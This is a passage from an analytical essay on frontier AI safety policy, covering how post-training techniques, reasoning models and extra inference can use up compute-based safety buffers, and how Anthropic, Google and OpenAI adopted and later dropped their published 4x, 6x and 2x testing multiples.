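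A gap measured for one danger would be weak evidence about others. If the developer studied 29 independent pairs of warning tests and dangerous tasks, and every gap exceeded 6x, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in ten similar pairs had a gap of 6x or less. The developer would also have to repeat part of the experiment with a different training method. If the gaps changed greatly, effective compute would be the wrong scale for measuring them, even if each curve looked smooth.

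Hacking is the natural capability to test first, because models now exist both below and above the dangerous level. OpenAI could train models between Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, and AISI could run them on Zero Energy with the set-up error corrected. If success rose from almost never to almost always within a 4x increase in effective compute, with no earlier sign in the results on separate steps, the critics would be right about hacking and no schedule based on 4x would be safe. If the rise took a 30x increase, the easier steps improved first, and staff correctly predicted the order in which steps improved, a developer could defend a 6x buffer with measurements.

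## Can one new technique use up a whole margin?

Such an experiment would measure the distance from alarm to danger for models that testers use in one fixed way. Outside the laboratory, people keep finding better ways to use a finished model. If a new technique improves a model as much as a sixfold increase in training compute would, it uses up a 6x buffer without any further training.

### Converting a better score into compute

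Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, looked at techniques that people apply after a model's initial training. Some give the model tools, such as a calculator or a web browser. Others change the prompt, run the model inside software that organises its work, pick the best of many answers, or produce better data for fine-tuning. The benefits are hard to compare, because ten extra points on a maths test may represent much more progress than ten on a general-knowledge quiz. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each benefit into a compute-equivalent gain, in four steps:

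1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure its score again with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach that higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

They ran no experiments and took the scores from earlier papers. One of those papers tried a technique called verification on GPT-3, using maths word problems. The researchers had the model write 100 solutions to each of 7,500 practice problems, then fine-tuned a copy of it, the verifier, to predict which solutions were correct. On a new problem, the original model writes 100 solutions and the verifier picks the one it rates highest.

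With a verifier, a small version of GPT-3 outscored the largest version, which the researchers had fine-tuned to answer directly. OpenAI had trained both on the same amount of text, so their training compute was proportional to their size, and the largest had used about 26 times as much. Even 26C was therefore too little to match the small model's new score, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute by more than 26x. Fine-tuning the verifier took only about 0.05% of the original training compute, but answering a problem took about 200 times as much inference compute as before.

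Where no such pair of models existed, Davidson and colleagues sometimes estimated the gain from a trend. For example, another team improved verifiers by having people check every step of a solution instead of only the final answer, which raised the score by about 8 points. On the same test, a model with roughly 200 times the pretraining compute scored 72% instead of 52%. If scores rise by the same amount each time compute is multiplied by the same factor, an 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

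### Gains beside a 6x buffer

Most of the techniques in the survey were worth more than 5x, and some more than 20x.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost as a share of training | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20x on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Learning to use a web browser | Over 13x on answering questions | 0.01% | Unchanged |
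| Picking the best of 100 answers with a verifier | Over 26x on maths | 0.05% | 200x |
| Training the verifier on each reasoning step | About 8x on maths | 0.001% | Unchanged |
| Six improvements to AlphaCode, a programming system | About 6x on coding | 0.45% | Under 2x |
| Running the model as an agent that tests and revises its code | Over 10x on coding | None | 80x |

Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the compute for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so those shares would be $500,000 and $5,000. Far more organisations can afford to improve a leading model than the very few that can train one.

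These gains look large compared with the 4x interval and 6x buffer in the first company policies. In the earlier example, the alarm was at 10 units of effective compute, the danger level was at 60, and a model passed its test at 9.9. A technique with a 5x gain would make that model perform like one at 49.5 units, just short of the danger level. An 8x gain would take it to 79 units and a 26x gain to 257, both past the danger level.

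That calculation assumes the testers hadn't used the technique. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best techniques available, and a developer that does so has already counted their benefit in the score. The buffer then has to cover only what a new technique adds to the existing ones. The 26x gain from verification overstates this, because the baseline was a model giving a single answer. The 8x gain from checking each reasoning step is a better guide, since its baseline already had a verifier. AlphaCode's baseline was also advanced, since it generated thousands of programs and discarded those that failed simple tests. These fairer comparisons give smaller gains, but even these gains are about as large as the whole buffer.

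### Gains that depend on the test

Researchers who invent a technique usually choose which tests to report, and they have good reason to pick ones where it does well. Davidson and colleagues add to this bias by generally keeping the highest gain they could calculate on each test. The model that learned to use tools gained more than 20x on maths questions but nothing on translation, even though its tools included a translator.

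Davidson and colleagues' estimates of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before answering, varied widely with the data they used. Using results from Google's PaLM models, they put the gain at more than 9x on many tests. But Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, which made extra training look less useful than it was. With newer models, they got between 1.2x and 2x on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, the larger model without the technique did worse than the smaller one, so the calculation gave a meaningless result. The first estimate would exhaust a 6x buffer, while the newer ones would leave at least 3x.

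A large compute-equivalent gain can also mean that extra training hardly helps on that test. If ten times more training adds b points, a technique that adds Δ points is equivalent to multiplying training by 10^(Δ/b). The same ten-point improvement therefore converts to a much larger multiple when b is small.

| Points added by 10x training | Value of a technique that adds 10 points | Points covered by a 6x buffer |
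|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.2x | 15.6 |
| 10 | 10x | 7.8 |
| 5 | 100x | 3.9 |

Davidson and colleagues applied this formula to an agent that answered questions by searching for information. The agent scored 39 points more than an earlier one, and they estimated that ten times more training compute would add 15 points. The gain was therefore equivalent to using about 400 times more compute. They called this estimate very uncertain because the trend was based on two models. For a maths model that chose the most common of many answers, the same kind of calculation gave a gain of 1.2 million times, which they considered implausible.

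A developer still can't dismiss these cases. Where extra training adds little, as in the last row of the table, a 6x buffer covers less than four points, and an ordinary improvement in technique can use it up. The exaggerated multiple then correctly indicates that the buffer is too small for that test.

For some techniques, the compute-equivalent gain is undefined. One group connected several copies of GPT-4 to laboratory equipment, and the resulting agent planned and carried out the synthesis of several chemicals. A model that can only produce text couldn't do this with any amount of training, so there is no C′ to estimate, and testers have to try the combined system.

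Gains from different techniques may not multiply either. Davidson and colleagues suspected that each additional technique helps less, but had too little data to check. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, reports an experiment on improvements to the design and training of small language models. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7x, but the combined improvements produced a gain of only 7.9x. If two post-training techniques worth 5x each overlapped to the same degree, the pair would be worth about 8.7x instead of 25x, and even 8.7x would exceed the buffer.

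### Reasoning models

The survey came out before the first reasoning model, o1, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates how much more pretraining GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1. Epoch fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's models, then found the compute level that matched o1's score. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, the gain was equivalent to about 9x the pretraining compute. Across several tests and pairs of models, it was around 10x, with a range from 1x to 100x, although the reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute.

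In a separate article written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, Epoch AI reported that o1 scored 77% on GPQA and GPT-4o scored 48%. If OpenAI had spent the extra compute on more pretraining instead, the score would hardly have changed. On this estimate, a single new method delivered more improvement than a 6x buffer allows for.

The benefit varied a lot by task. Maths scores rose sharply, but about 10% of the tests that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and models got little better at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. The analysts suggest that developers can train more easily for tasks whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress around the arrival of reasoning models on every measure except a test that allows five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools. If dangerous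 tasks differ as much, reasoning training could use up the safety margin for hacking and leave the one for biology almost intact.

A developer that adds reasoning training to its own model can test the result before releasing it. But a rule to test at every 4x increase in effective compute may not require this. If the developer estimates effective compute from pretraining loss, which doesn't reflect later training, the estimate won't change, and the developer would then rely on the calendar rule.

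Someone with a model's weights could add the training too. The Chinese company DeepSeek raised a model's score on a maths competition from 10% to 71% through reinforcement learning, using about a fifth as much compute as the model's pretraining. A fifth is far more than the 1% Anthropic allowed for when considering what a thief might do, but some governments could afford it.

### What extra inference is worth

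Reasoning models also use more inference compute on each answer. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended reasoning, and attributed the gain about equally to the new training and the longer reasoning. If the total gain was 10x, each contributed about 3.2x, since 3.2 × 3.2 is roughly 10. Extended reasoning made the model's output 10 to 20 times longer.

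This allows a rough check on the exchange rate in the worked example, where 10x more inference was worth 3x more training. Two cases from Davidson and colleagues allow another check. In one, a small AlphaCode model generating a million candidate programs per problem beat a model generating a thousand, even though the second model had 100 times as much training compute.

| Case | Extra inference | Equivalent in training | Rate for 10x inference |
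|---|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10x to 20x | About 3.2x | 2.4x to 3.2x |
| Verification on maths problems | 200x | Over 26x | Over 4.1x |
| More candidate programs from AlphaCode | 1,000x | Over 100x | Over 4.6x |

The rates are approximate, and the verification figure includes some benefit from training the verifier. All three fall within the range of 1.6x to 6.3x that the earlier example assumed. At these rates, an attacker with ten times the testers' budget would reduce a 6x buffer to between 1.3x and 2.5x, which is too little to cover a 4x interval. The rate may be lower for biology, where answers are harder to check.

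Testers can reduce this part of the elicitation gap by using more inference compute themselves. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports scores at a range of inference budgets and warns that tests with a low budget can miss abilities that appear only at higher budgets. Such tests may miss more as models advance, because newer models may make better use of a larger budget.

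An expensive test can also give early warning. Forethought estimates that better methods and cheaper hardware together cut the cost of a given AI result to about a quarter each year. At that rate, something that costs 1,000 times what most attackers can afford today will be affordable in about five years. A developer that pays for a few very expensive attempts now can see what its model may later do cheaply, but the attempts only show what existing techniques can achieve.

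### A small budget on a hacking contest

Most of these gains were measured on harmless tests. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent using eight hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. They started with an open model from Alibaba and allowed no help from people or stronger models.

The attacker could let the agent try a problem repeatedly, give it more steps in each attempt, or have it rewrite its own instructions after a failure. The attacker could also fine-tune the model on the agent's successful solutions to similar problems, or have the agent redesign the software that organised its work. On problems from a hacking contest for secondary-school students, the eight hours of computing raised the success rate by more than 40% relative to the starting point. More attempts and more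 steps both helped, with diminishing returns.

Wei and colleagues did not convert this improvement into training compute, and nobody else seems to have published a compute-equivalent gain for a hazardous task. The conversion would require knowing how quickly the hacking score rises with training compute. Suppose the improvement raised an agent's score from 50% to 70%. If ten times the training compute adds 20 points, the improvement is worth 10x and uses up the whole buffer. If it adds 40 points, the improvement is worth 3.2x and leaves a buffer of 1.9x.

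The target also affects how much extra computing helps. An attacker who has a copy of a program can attack it thousands of times from the same starting point, and can usually tell at once when an attempt works. A live system may lock an account after a few wrong passwords or block the attacker's address, so extra attempts help much less. The same model could therefore have no margin left for finding flaws in downloaded software but still have most of its margin for breaking into a company's network.

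### Multipliers that change with size and data

The problem extends to pretraining, where effective compute represents a better method as a fixed multiplier. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares transformers, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM design. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The paper's projection to the amounts of compute in use in 2017 gives a ratio of about 77.

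Suppose a developer measures a 7.9x gain from a new design in a small trial and assumes the same gain for its next large model, where the true gain is 29x. It will underestimate the model's effective compute by a factor of 3.7, and a 6x buffer will really be about 1.6x. Most of the other changes the researchers tested had about the same effect at every model size they tried, so this error is mainly a risk with major design changes. The 77x figure is an extrapolation, because the researchers' largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the size of any future effect is even harder to know.

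The same study gives an extreme example of how the baseline affects the measured rate of progress. The example is a series of ever larger transformers that use mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. Their efficiency multiplier grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2x when measured against ordinary transformers.

Better training data accounts for much of the gain too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. A given loss means something different when the data changes, so they compared the models on ten fairly easy tests rather than by loss. At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of improvements in data were worth 12.0x in compute,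 and improvements in the models were worth 3.7x.

The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent. If they were fully independent, their multipliers would combine to about 44x, unlike those of the overlapping changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested. But Patel and Han warn that cleaner data may matter less for large models, which have more room to absorb poor text. They also think much of the value of better model designs comes from making very large training runs possible, which an experiment at 10¹⁹ operations can't measure. Because the experiment used a millionth of the compute in the European Union's threshold, neither multiplier can safely be applied to a leading model.

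Estimates of overall progress differ on how long a buffer would last. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year, so a 6x buffer would cover about one year of average software progress. With the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues found, it would last nearly 21 months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a halving time of about two months, which would make the buffer last about five months. That estimate tracks the cheapest model to reach a given capability, so it is better evidence of how soon others can copy a dangerous model than of how soon a leading developer will build the first one.

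A single figure for effective compute can still help a company plan, and *GATE* notes that major AI laboratories use the concept this way. A 3x error in a plan for next year's hardware is expensive but correctable. The same error in a 6x safety buffer removes more than half of the buffer on a logarithmic scale. A developer that states a buffer therefore needs to say which task, model size and baseline it applies to, and to measure a separate multiplier wherever these differ widely.

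### The case for a larger margin

Defenders can reply that all this supports their method, because without the conversion nobody could have compared eight extra points on a maths test with a 6x buffer and seen that the buffer was too small. Davidson and colleagues come close to this argument when they treat a test result as a lower bound on what a model could do and suggest a safety buffer to allow for later techniques.

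The reply also gives a way to calculate a larger buffer. If a developer wants to cover one new technique that appears just after a test, as well as the 4x growth it allows before the next test, the buffer must be at least four times the technique's gain.

| Gain from the new technique | Buffer needed | How early the alarm goes off at 9x growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2x, the highest of the later estimates for chain of thought | 8x | 11 months |
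| 8x, as for checking each reasoning step | 32x | 19 months |
| 10x, as for reasoning models | 40x | 20 months |
| 26x, as for verification | 104x | 25 months |

By this standard, a 6x buffer with a 4x interval leaves room for a new technique worth at most 1.5x. Even the lowest row in the table would require a larger buffer.

The evidence doesn't settle which row to use, since the estimates for chain of thought alone would justify buffers from about 5x to more than 36x. This uncertainty is a fair objection to any exact figure, but it doesn't justify choosing 6x. To defend 6x, a developer would have to show that the next technique will add very little on the dangerous task, and the results for reasoning models make that hard to believe for hacking. The case for any particular multiple is much weaker for biology, where nobody seems to have measured such gains.

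The developer could also reduce the need for a buffer. Testing after every 2x increase instead of every 4x would halve each figure in the middle column. Davidson and colleagues point out that a company needs less of a buffer if it monitors how customers use its model and can restrict access. But retesting the model with a new technique takes time (METR estimates perhaps a month for the elicitation alone), and attackers may use the technique in the meantime.

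### Techniques not yet invented

A developer that sets its buffer from past gains assumes that future techniques will resemble past ones. Even if they do, a buffer that only matches the largest past gain may soon be too small. Davidson and colleagues made 13 estimates of compute-equivalent gain. If new techniques came from the same pool, the next one would have a 1 in 14 chance (about 7%) of beating all 13, and there would be a 5 in 18 chance (about 28%) that at least one of the next five would.

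The buffer would also be enormous. The largest gain in the survey is more than 3,900x, for training GPT-3 to follow instructions. At 9x growth a year, a buffer that size would set off the alarm almost four years before the danger. Davidson and colleagues call the figure overly optimistic, because people judged the model on the quality it had been trained to improve, and several standard language tests showed little or no gain. A developer would be right to leave that gain out. But once the developer decides which past gains are relevant to a bioweapon or a cyberattack, the size of the buffer depends on expert judgment as well as on the record.

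Average progress is a poor guide to the size of the next improvement. Suppose techniques improve models by 10x every two years. If progress is steady, a developer that needs six months to respond could use a small margin, since models would improve by only 1.8x in that time. If the whole 10x comes from one invention, as it roughly did with reasoning models, the developer needs a 10x margin from the first day. Davidson and colleagues propose tracking how the best available gain rises over time to help set safety buffers. This would be more useful if it also recorded the largest single jump on each dangerous task.

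If a developer publishes a model's weights, the allowance has to cover every technique that people will invent while the model remains useful. Three successive techniques that each added 5x would take the model 125x beyond its tested level if their gains multiplied, and about 26x if they overlapped as much as the changes in the experiment by Gundlach and colleagues. Even the lower figure is more than four times the 6x buffer. Before publishing, the developer would need evidence that the model lacked some essential part of the dangerous ability, such as knowledge absent from its training data, and that no cheap technique could supply that part.

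## Do written numbers lead to better safety decisions?

Past techniques could justify a buffer of 5x or one of more than 36x, so a developer that writes down 6x is guessing. Defenders still want the guess written down because they expect it to improve decisions, while critics expect people to trust it too much or find ways around it. The relevant evidence comes from three companies that published compute multiples in 2023 and 2024 and have since dropped most of those multiples, and from psychology experiments on how people produce and read numerical estimates.

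### The multiples that companies published

In September 2023 Anthropic published its 4x testing interval and 6x safety buffer. That December, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for tests as often as needed to catch any "non-trivial capability change", including whenever effective compute had more than doubled or researchers had made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google chose a 6x testing interval in 2024.

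| Company | Increase that called for a test | Tests a year at 9x growth | Calendar rule | Safety buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4x | 1.6 | Every three months | 6x |
| OpenAI, 2023 | More than 2x | 3.2 | None | No multiple |
| Google, 2024 | 6x | 1.2 | Every three months of fine-tuning progress | 6x, or three months of fine-tuning |

The promises differed in strength. Anthropic wrote that it "will" test on this schedule, while Google wrote that it was "aiming" to. OpenAI gave 2x as one example of when its continual testing would happen, but in its public summary, which the blogger thezvi quoted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, it promised tests at every 2x during training runs.

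OpenAI also handled the gap between alarm and danger differently. It would apply stronger safeguards when a model reached a risk level or when staff forecast that it would. In one example from the framework, staff discover a much better prompting technique and forecast that a model still in training will pose a "critical" hacking risk within six months, so managers pause training until safeguards are ready. The forecast serves as a safety buffer measured in months instead of multiples of compute.

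Google equated its 6x compute multiple with a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. This is consistent with splitting extra compute evenly between a bigger model and more data, since each would then grow by √6, or about 2.4x. But none of the three companies explained how it chose its multiple, except that Anthropic said the buffer should be larger than the interval.

### Tests that the 4x rule excused

The clearest public case of a multiple affecting a decision came in June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to the model card, the new model was more capable than Claude 3 Opus, which had gone through the full evaluation, but it had not passed the 4x threshold that would have required another one. Anthropic ran safety tests anyway because it considered regular testing before a release important even when its policy didn't require it.

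By August 2025, Anthropic had a rule that "no further testing is necessary" if a model fell below both the 4x threshold and a six-month limit. That month, the company reported that Claude Opus 4.1 was below both limits relative to Claude Opus 4, but it again chose to test the model.

These cases are weak evidence against the fear that a company will do only the minimum its number requires. Anthropic decided how thorough the voluntary tests should be, and a company in more of a hurry could have used the same exemption to skip them.

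The rule did limit how much models could improve without a full assessment, because Anthropic compared each model with the last one fully assessed, not the last one released. If two successive models each improved by 3x, the first would not need a full assessment, but the second would, because it would be 9x beyond the last assessed model.

No company seems to have published a case in which a compute multiple caused a launch delay or a test that managers would otherwise have skipped. Outsiders would have trouble spotting such a case, because a company that tests on schedule rarely reveals what it would have done without the schedule.

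### Three days late

Anthropic reviewed its compliance with its first policy a year after adopting it, and *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reports a small number of shortfalls. Staff completed one set of evaluations three days late. The company had been unclear about how and where to record changes to its placeholder evaluations. In some tests, the model might have performed slightly better if staff had used standard techniques, such as having it reason step by step or picking the best of several answers.

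Anthropic judged that all of these posed minimal risk because it had used the three extra days to improve the evaluations and its models were still far enough from the thresholds. A rough calculation supports that judgment for the delay. At 9x growth a year, effective compute rises by about 1.8% in three days, which is negligible compared with a 6x buffer.

The weaker elicitation could have mattered more than the three-day delay. Even the lowest later estimate of the gain from step-by-step reasoning, 1.2x, is about ten times as large as three days of growth on a logarithmic scale. But the delay was much easier to establish because the policy set a date. For elicitation, the policy set only a general standard, that testers should come close to the best techniques the company knew. Anthropic could therefore report how many days late it was, but for elicitation it could say only that performance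 might have been "slightly better".

This gives some support to written rules, since Anthropic found and published a breach that nobody outside the company could have detected. One drawback is that a precise deadline draws attention to small, countable failures, while a failure that could use up more of the margin stays vague. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance.

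### Why Anthropic dropped the 6x buffer

When Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024, it kept the 4x interval, replaced the three-month rule with one based on six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation, and dropped the 6x buffer.

In explaining both changes, the company said the three-month schedule had "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations" over more comprehensive testing and better methods. Under the new policy, it aimed to finish each full assessment, including the decision that followed, within about a month. At that pace, quarterly assessments would take about four months a year and half-yearly ones about two. The three-month rule was inconvenient, but a safety team could also reasonably prefer two good assessments a year to four hurried ones.

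Anthropic's reason for dropping the buffer was closer to what critics had been saying. It wrote that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict confidently the precise buffer needed between current models and a dangerous capability, though it still called such predictions an aspirational goal. Instead of using the 6x buffer, staff had to argue that the dangerous capability was far enough away, match the effort that realistic attackers would make, and estimate informally how much further scaling and research would improve the model.

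The longer calendar rule could also have let models exceed the old 6x buffer between tests. In a footnote, Anthropic informally estimated that improvements after pretraining were worth a factor of 3 a year, which is about 1.32x in three months and 1.73x in six. If the compute rule covers pretraining and the calendar rule covers everything else, a model could improve by almost 5.3x (4 × 1.32) between tests under the old schedule, which is within the buffer, but by almost 6.9x (4 × 1.73) under the new one. Anthropic didn't give this as a reason for dropping the buffer, but anyone can check whether the buffer was compatible with the new schedule because the company published the numbers.

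The 2024 policy added two uses of effective compute. If a model fell just short of a dangerous capability, the official in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual 4x. If a model needed stronger security that wasn't ready, Anthropic would not train another model of comparable or greater capability, defined as at least 1x the first model's effective compute. Unlike the 6x buffer, both rules compare two existing models.

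### From "4x" to "significantly more capable"

Anthropic kept the 4x rule in its May 2025 policy, then dropped it in February 2026 when it rewrote the whole policy. The main reason it gave for the rewrite was competition, not measurement. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused for safety while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, so it no longer wanted to promise the strictest measures regardless of what its competitors did. It also said it could not specify in much detail, in advance, which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a risk threshold.

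Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a model it uses only internally, it publishes the analysis within 30 days of judging that the model significantly increases risk from misalignment or automated research.

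The policy doesn't define "significantly". Its 2024 predecessor used a similar phrase, "notably more capable", but defined it as a 4x increase in effective compute or six months of other improvements. An employee who thought the company had skipped a required test could have pointed to a measurement of 4.3x, whereas someone who thinks Anthropic should have published an analysis in 2026 has to argue about what "significantly" means.

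The reports contain more than a multiple could. In them, Anthropic has to cover safeguards and possible misbehaviour as well as capability, review past decisions, and explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. Outsiders learn more about Anthropic's reasoning than they did in 2023, but they have less information for judging whether an assessment came too late.

### How Google and OpenAI moved away from their multiples

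Google hoped to be using its first framework by early 2025. On 4 February 2025 it published version 2.0, without the 6x figure, so it may never have run the 6x schedule in full. Google now planned to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might represent an exceptional increase in capability. It explained in footnotes why it had removed autonomy as a separate risk category and changed its process for deployment safeguards, but it gave no reason for dropping 6x when describing the new testing arrangements.

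Google's alert thresholds have led to action at least once, even without a published multiple. In its 2025 report on the Gemini 2.5 models, Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for one of its critical levels in hacking. The company thought a revised model might reach the critical level itself within the next few months, and accelerated its work on safeguards. Outsiders can't tell how large a gap Google had intended to leave between the alert threshold and the critical level.

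OpenAI changed its criteria for when to test a model in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which now covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks existing safeguards don't address. Examples include every frontier model the company plans to release, AI agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only staff use them, and smaller updates with "unexpectedly significant" increases in capability. An internal safety group decides unclear cases.

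The practical difference is largest during training. Suppose a training run takes a model to 16 times the effective compute of its predecessor. Under the 2x rule, staff would test at about 2x, 4x, 8x and 16x. Under the 2025 framework, they test before deployment, and test a partly trained model only if forecasts suggest it could pose a severe risk during development.

OpenAI listed twelve changes in the new version, including a lower priority for safety drills, but did not mention the 2x rule. It did say that advances in reasoning were unlocking new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm", and that it was releasing better models more often. Such a rule would be less useful under these conditions, because an estimate of effective compute based on pretraining loss would miss the gains from reasoning. OpenAI responded with automated tests that it could run on every covered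 release and slower expert investigations to check them.

The critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the new version is more clearly structured than the old one, but that its sections on safeguards mostly don't state how much assurance the company requires. It concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

### Whether the numbers failed

The five figures disappeared for different reasons.

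| Figure | Replacement | Company's reason | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three-month rule | Six months | Frequent tests crowded out better ones | Inconvenient |
| Anthropic's 6x buffer | An argued case and informal forecasts | Evaluation science too immature | Failed for lack of evidence |
| Anthropic's 4x interval | "Significantly more capable" | Tests too hard to specify in advance | Dropped in a wider rewrite |
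| Google's 6x interval and buffer | "Regularly" and an unnumbered buffer | None for the multiple | Unknown |
| OpenAI's 2x interval | Tests tied to deployments | None for the multiple | Probably overtaken by reasoning models |

Of these multiples, only Anthropic's 6x buffer failed in the way critics predicted. The company admitted that it couldn't support the figure. Nobody has shown that any of the multiples led a company to miss a dangerous capability, or that any prevented a bad decision.

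In the most serious cases on record, companies relied on evidence other than compute multiples. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections after weighing test results and expert opinion. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites the same kinds of evidence for its warning about the Astra model. Either company could have used a compute multiple to decide when to test, but the decisions depended on what testers found.

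All this evidence comes from three companies that wrote their own rules and chose what to disclose. Each faced growing commercial pressure over the same years, and a firm has an incentive to call an inconvenient number unscientific. Anthropic's explanation for dropping its 6x margin is believable mainly because outside researchers had already reached the same conclusion.

### The numbers that companies kept

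All three companies still use numbers to define one danger, AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Google's 2024 framework had a threshold for models that could speed up algorithmic progress by 3x. The 2025 version changed this to AI progress running substantially faster than in 2020–2024, with 2x as an example. OpenAI's most serious level is reached when a generational improvement, like the one from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months.

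Anthropic has expressed its version in effective compute. In 2024 it estimated that training compute had been growing 4.2x a year, with algorithms contributing another 2.8x and later enhancements 3x, for a total of about 35x a year. A model would cross the threshold if it caused two years of such progress in one, which is 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000x. The July 2026 policy still refers to doubled progress, but its example uses yearly gains of 3x from compute and 3x from algorithms, which gives 9x in a normal year and 81x in a doubled one.

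The two figures for doubled progress, 1,000x and 81x, come from almost the same rule but differ by more than a factor of ten because they use different baselines. A figure like 81x therefore means little without its baseline. If effective compute grew 81x in a year, a company using the 9x baseline would conclude that progress had doubled. A company using the 35x baseline would calculate only about 1.2 normal years of progress (ln 81 / ln 35) and see no cause for alarm.

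These thresholds are easier to defend than a 6x buffer because companies can compare the present rate of progress with observed past rates. But Anthropic changed its definition in April 2026 and again in July, and says that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One problem was whether the threshold would be crossed if AI tools sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it down, leaving overall progress constant. Anthropic decided that it would not. Staff found this gap by discussing a written definition, which is how defenders say written definitions should work. However, the process took two revisions in five months, and the company still has to judge how much of any acceleration is due to AI.

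### What forecasters lose by rounding

No experiment seems to have compared safety teams that state a compute multiple with teams that don't. The closest research is on intelligence analysts, political forecasters and readers of climate reports.

The strongest evidence for precision comes from a forecasting tournament on world politics that a US intelligence research agency sponsored. Participants gave probabilities for events that would clearly either happen or not by a deadline. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) took 888,328 of these forecasts, replaced each probability with a single value for its verbal category, such as "very unlikely", and measured how much less accurate the forecasts became.

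The coarser forecasts were consistently less accurate, even when they used the seven categories that official guidance gives US intelligence analysts. The loss of accuracy didn't depend on extreme probabilities, short deadlines or one particular way of scoring. It also wasn't limited to people with rare talents that training couldn't develop.

One common scoring method, the Brier score, shows where the loss comes from. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster states f, the expected score is

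p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term is unavoidable uncertainty and the second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. In the official scale, "very unlikely" covers 5% to 20%. Suppose a forecaster correctly says 6%, and someone replaces this with the middle of the category, 12.5%. The expected score rises from 0.056 to 0.061, about 7%. That is a modest loss on one forecast, but a manager who has decided to act whenever the risk exceeds 10% would wrongly act.

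The formula also shows when precision has no value. If the true probability is 12.5% and an overconfident forecaster says 6%, rounding to the middle of the category makes the forecast more accurate. Friedman and colleagues found a benefit from precision because the tournament's forecasters could generally tell a 6% chance from a 12% one. Rounding would not reduce the accuracy of a forecaster without that skill.

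### How differently people read the same words

A judgment written in words can hide disagreement even among the people who wrote it. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, wrote in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had taken the phrase to mean odds of about 65/35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

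The psychologist David Budescu has tested the same problem with ordinary readers. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por gave 223 people sentences from reports by the UN's climate panel. The panel defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. Readers gave numbers much closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their answers also varied widely, partly with their political views and their beliefs about climate change.

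Participants who saw a numerical range beside each phrase distinguished the phrases more clearly, agreed with one another more and came closer to the official meanings. Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the study in 24 countries and 17 languages and again found that adding numbers helped (*The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*, 2014).

Anthropic's 2024 wording, "notably more capable" followed by "4x or more", used the format that worked best in these experiments, while "significantly more capable" uses the format that worked worst. If one manager takes "significantly" to mean a 2x improvement and another takes it to mean 6x, only the first will ask for a new risk analysis when a model improves by 4x, though both can believe they are following the policy.

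Adding a number makes the intended meaning clearer, but it doesn't make the underlying judgment any better.

### Whether figures make people overconfident

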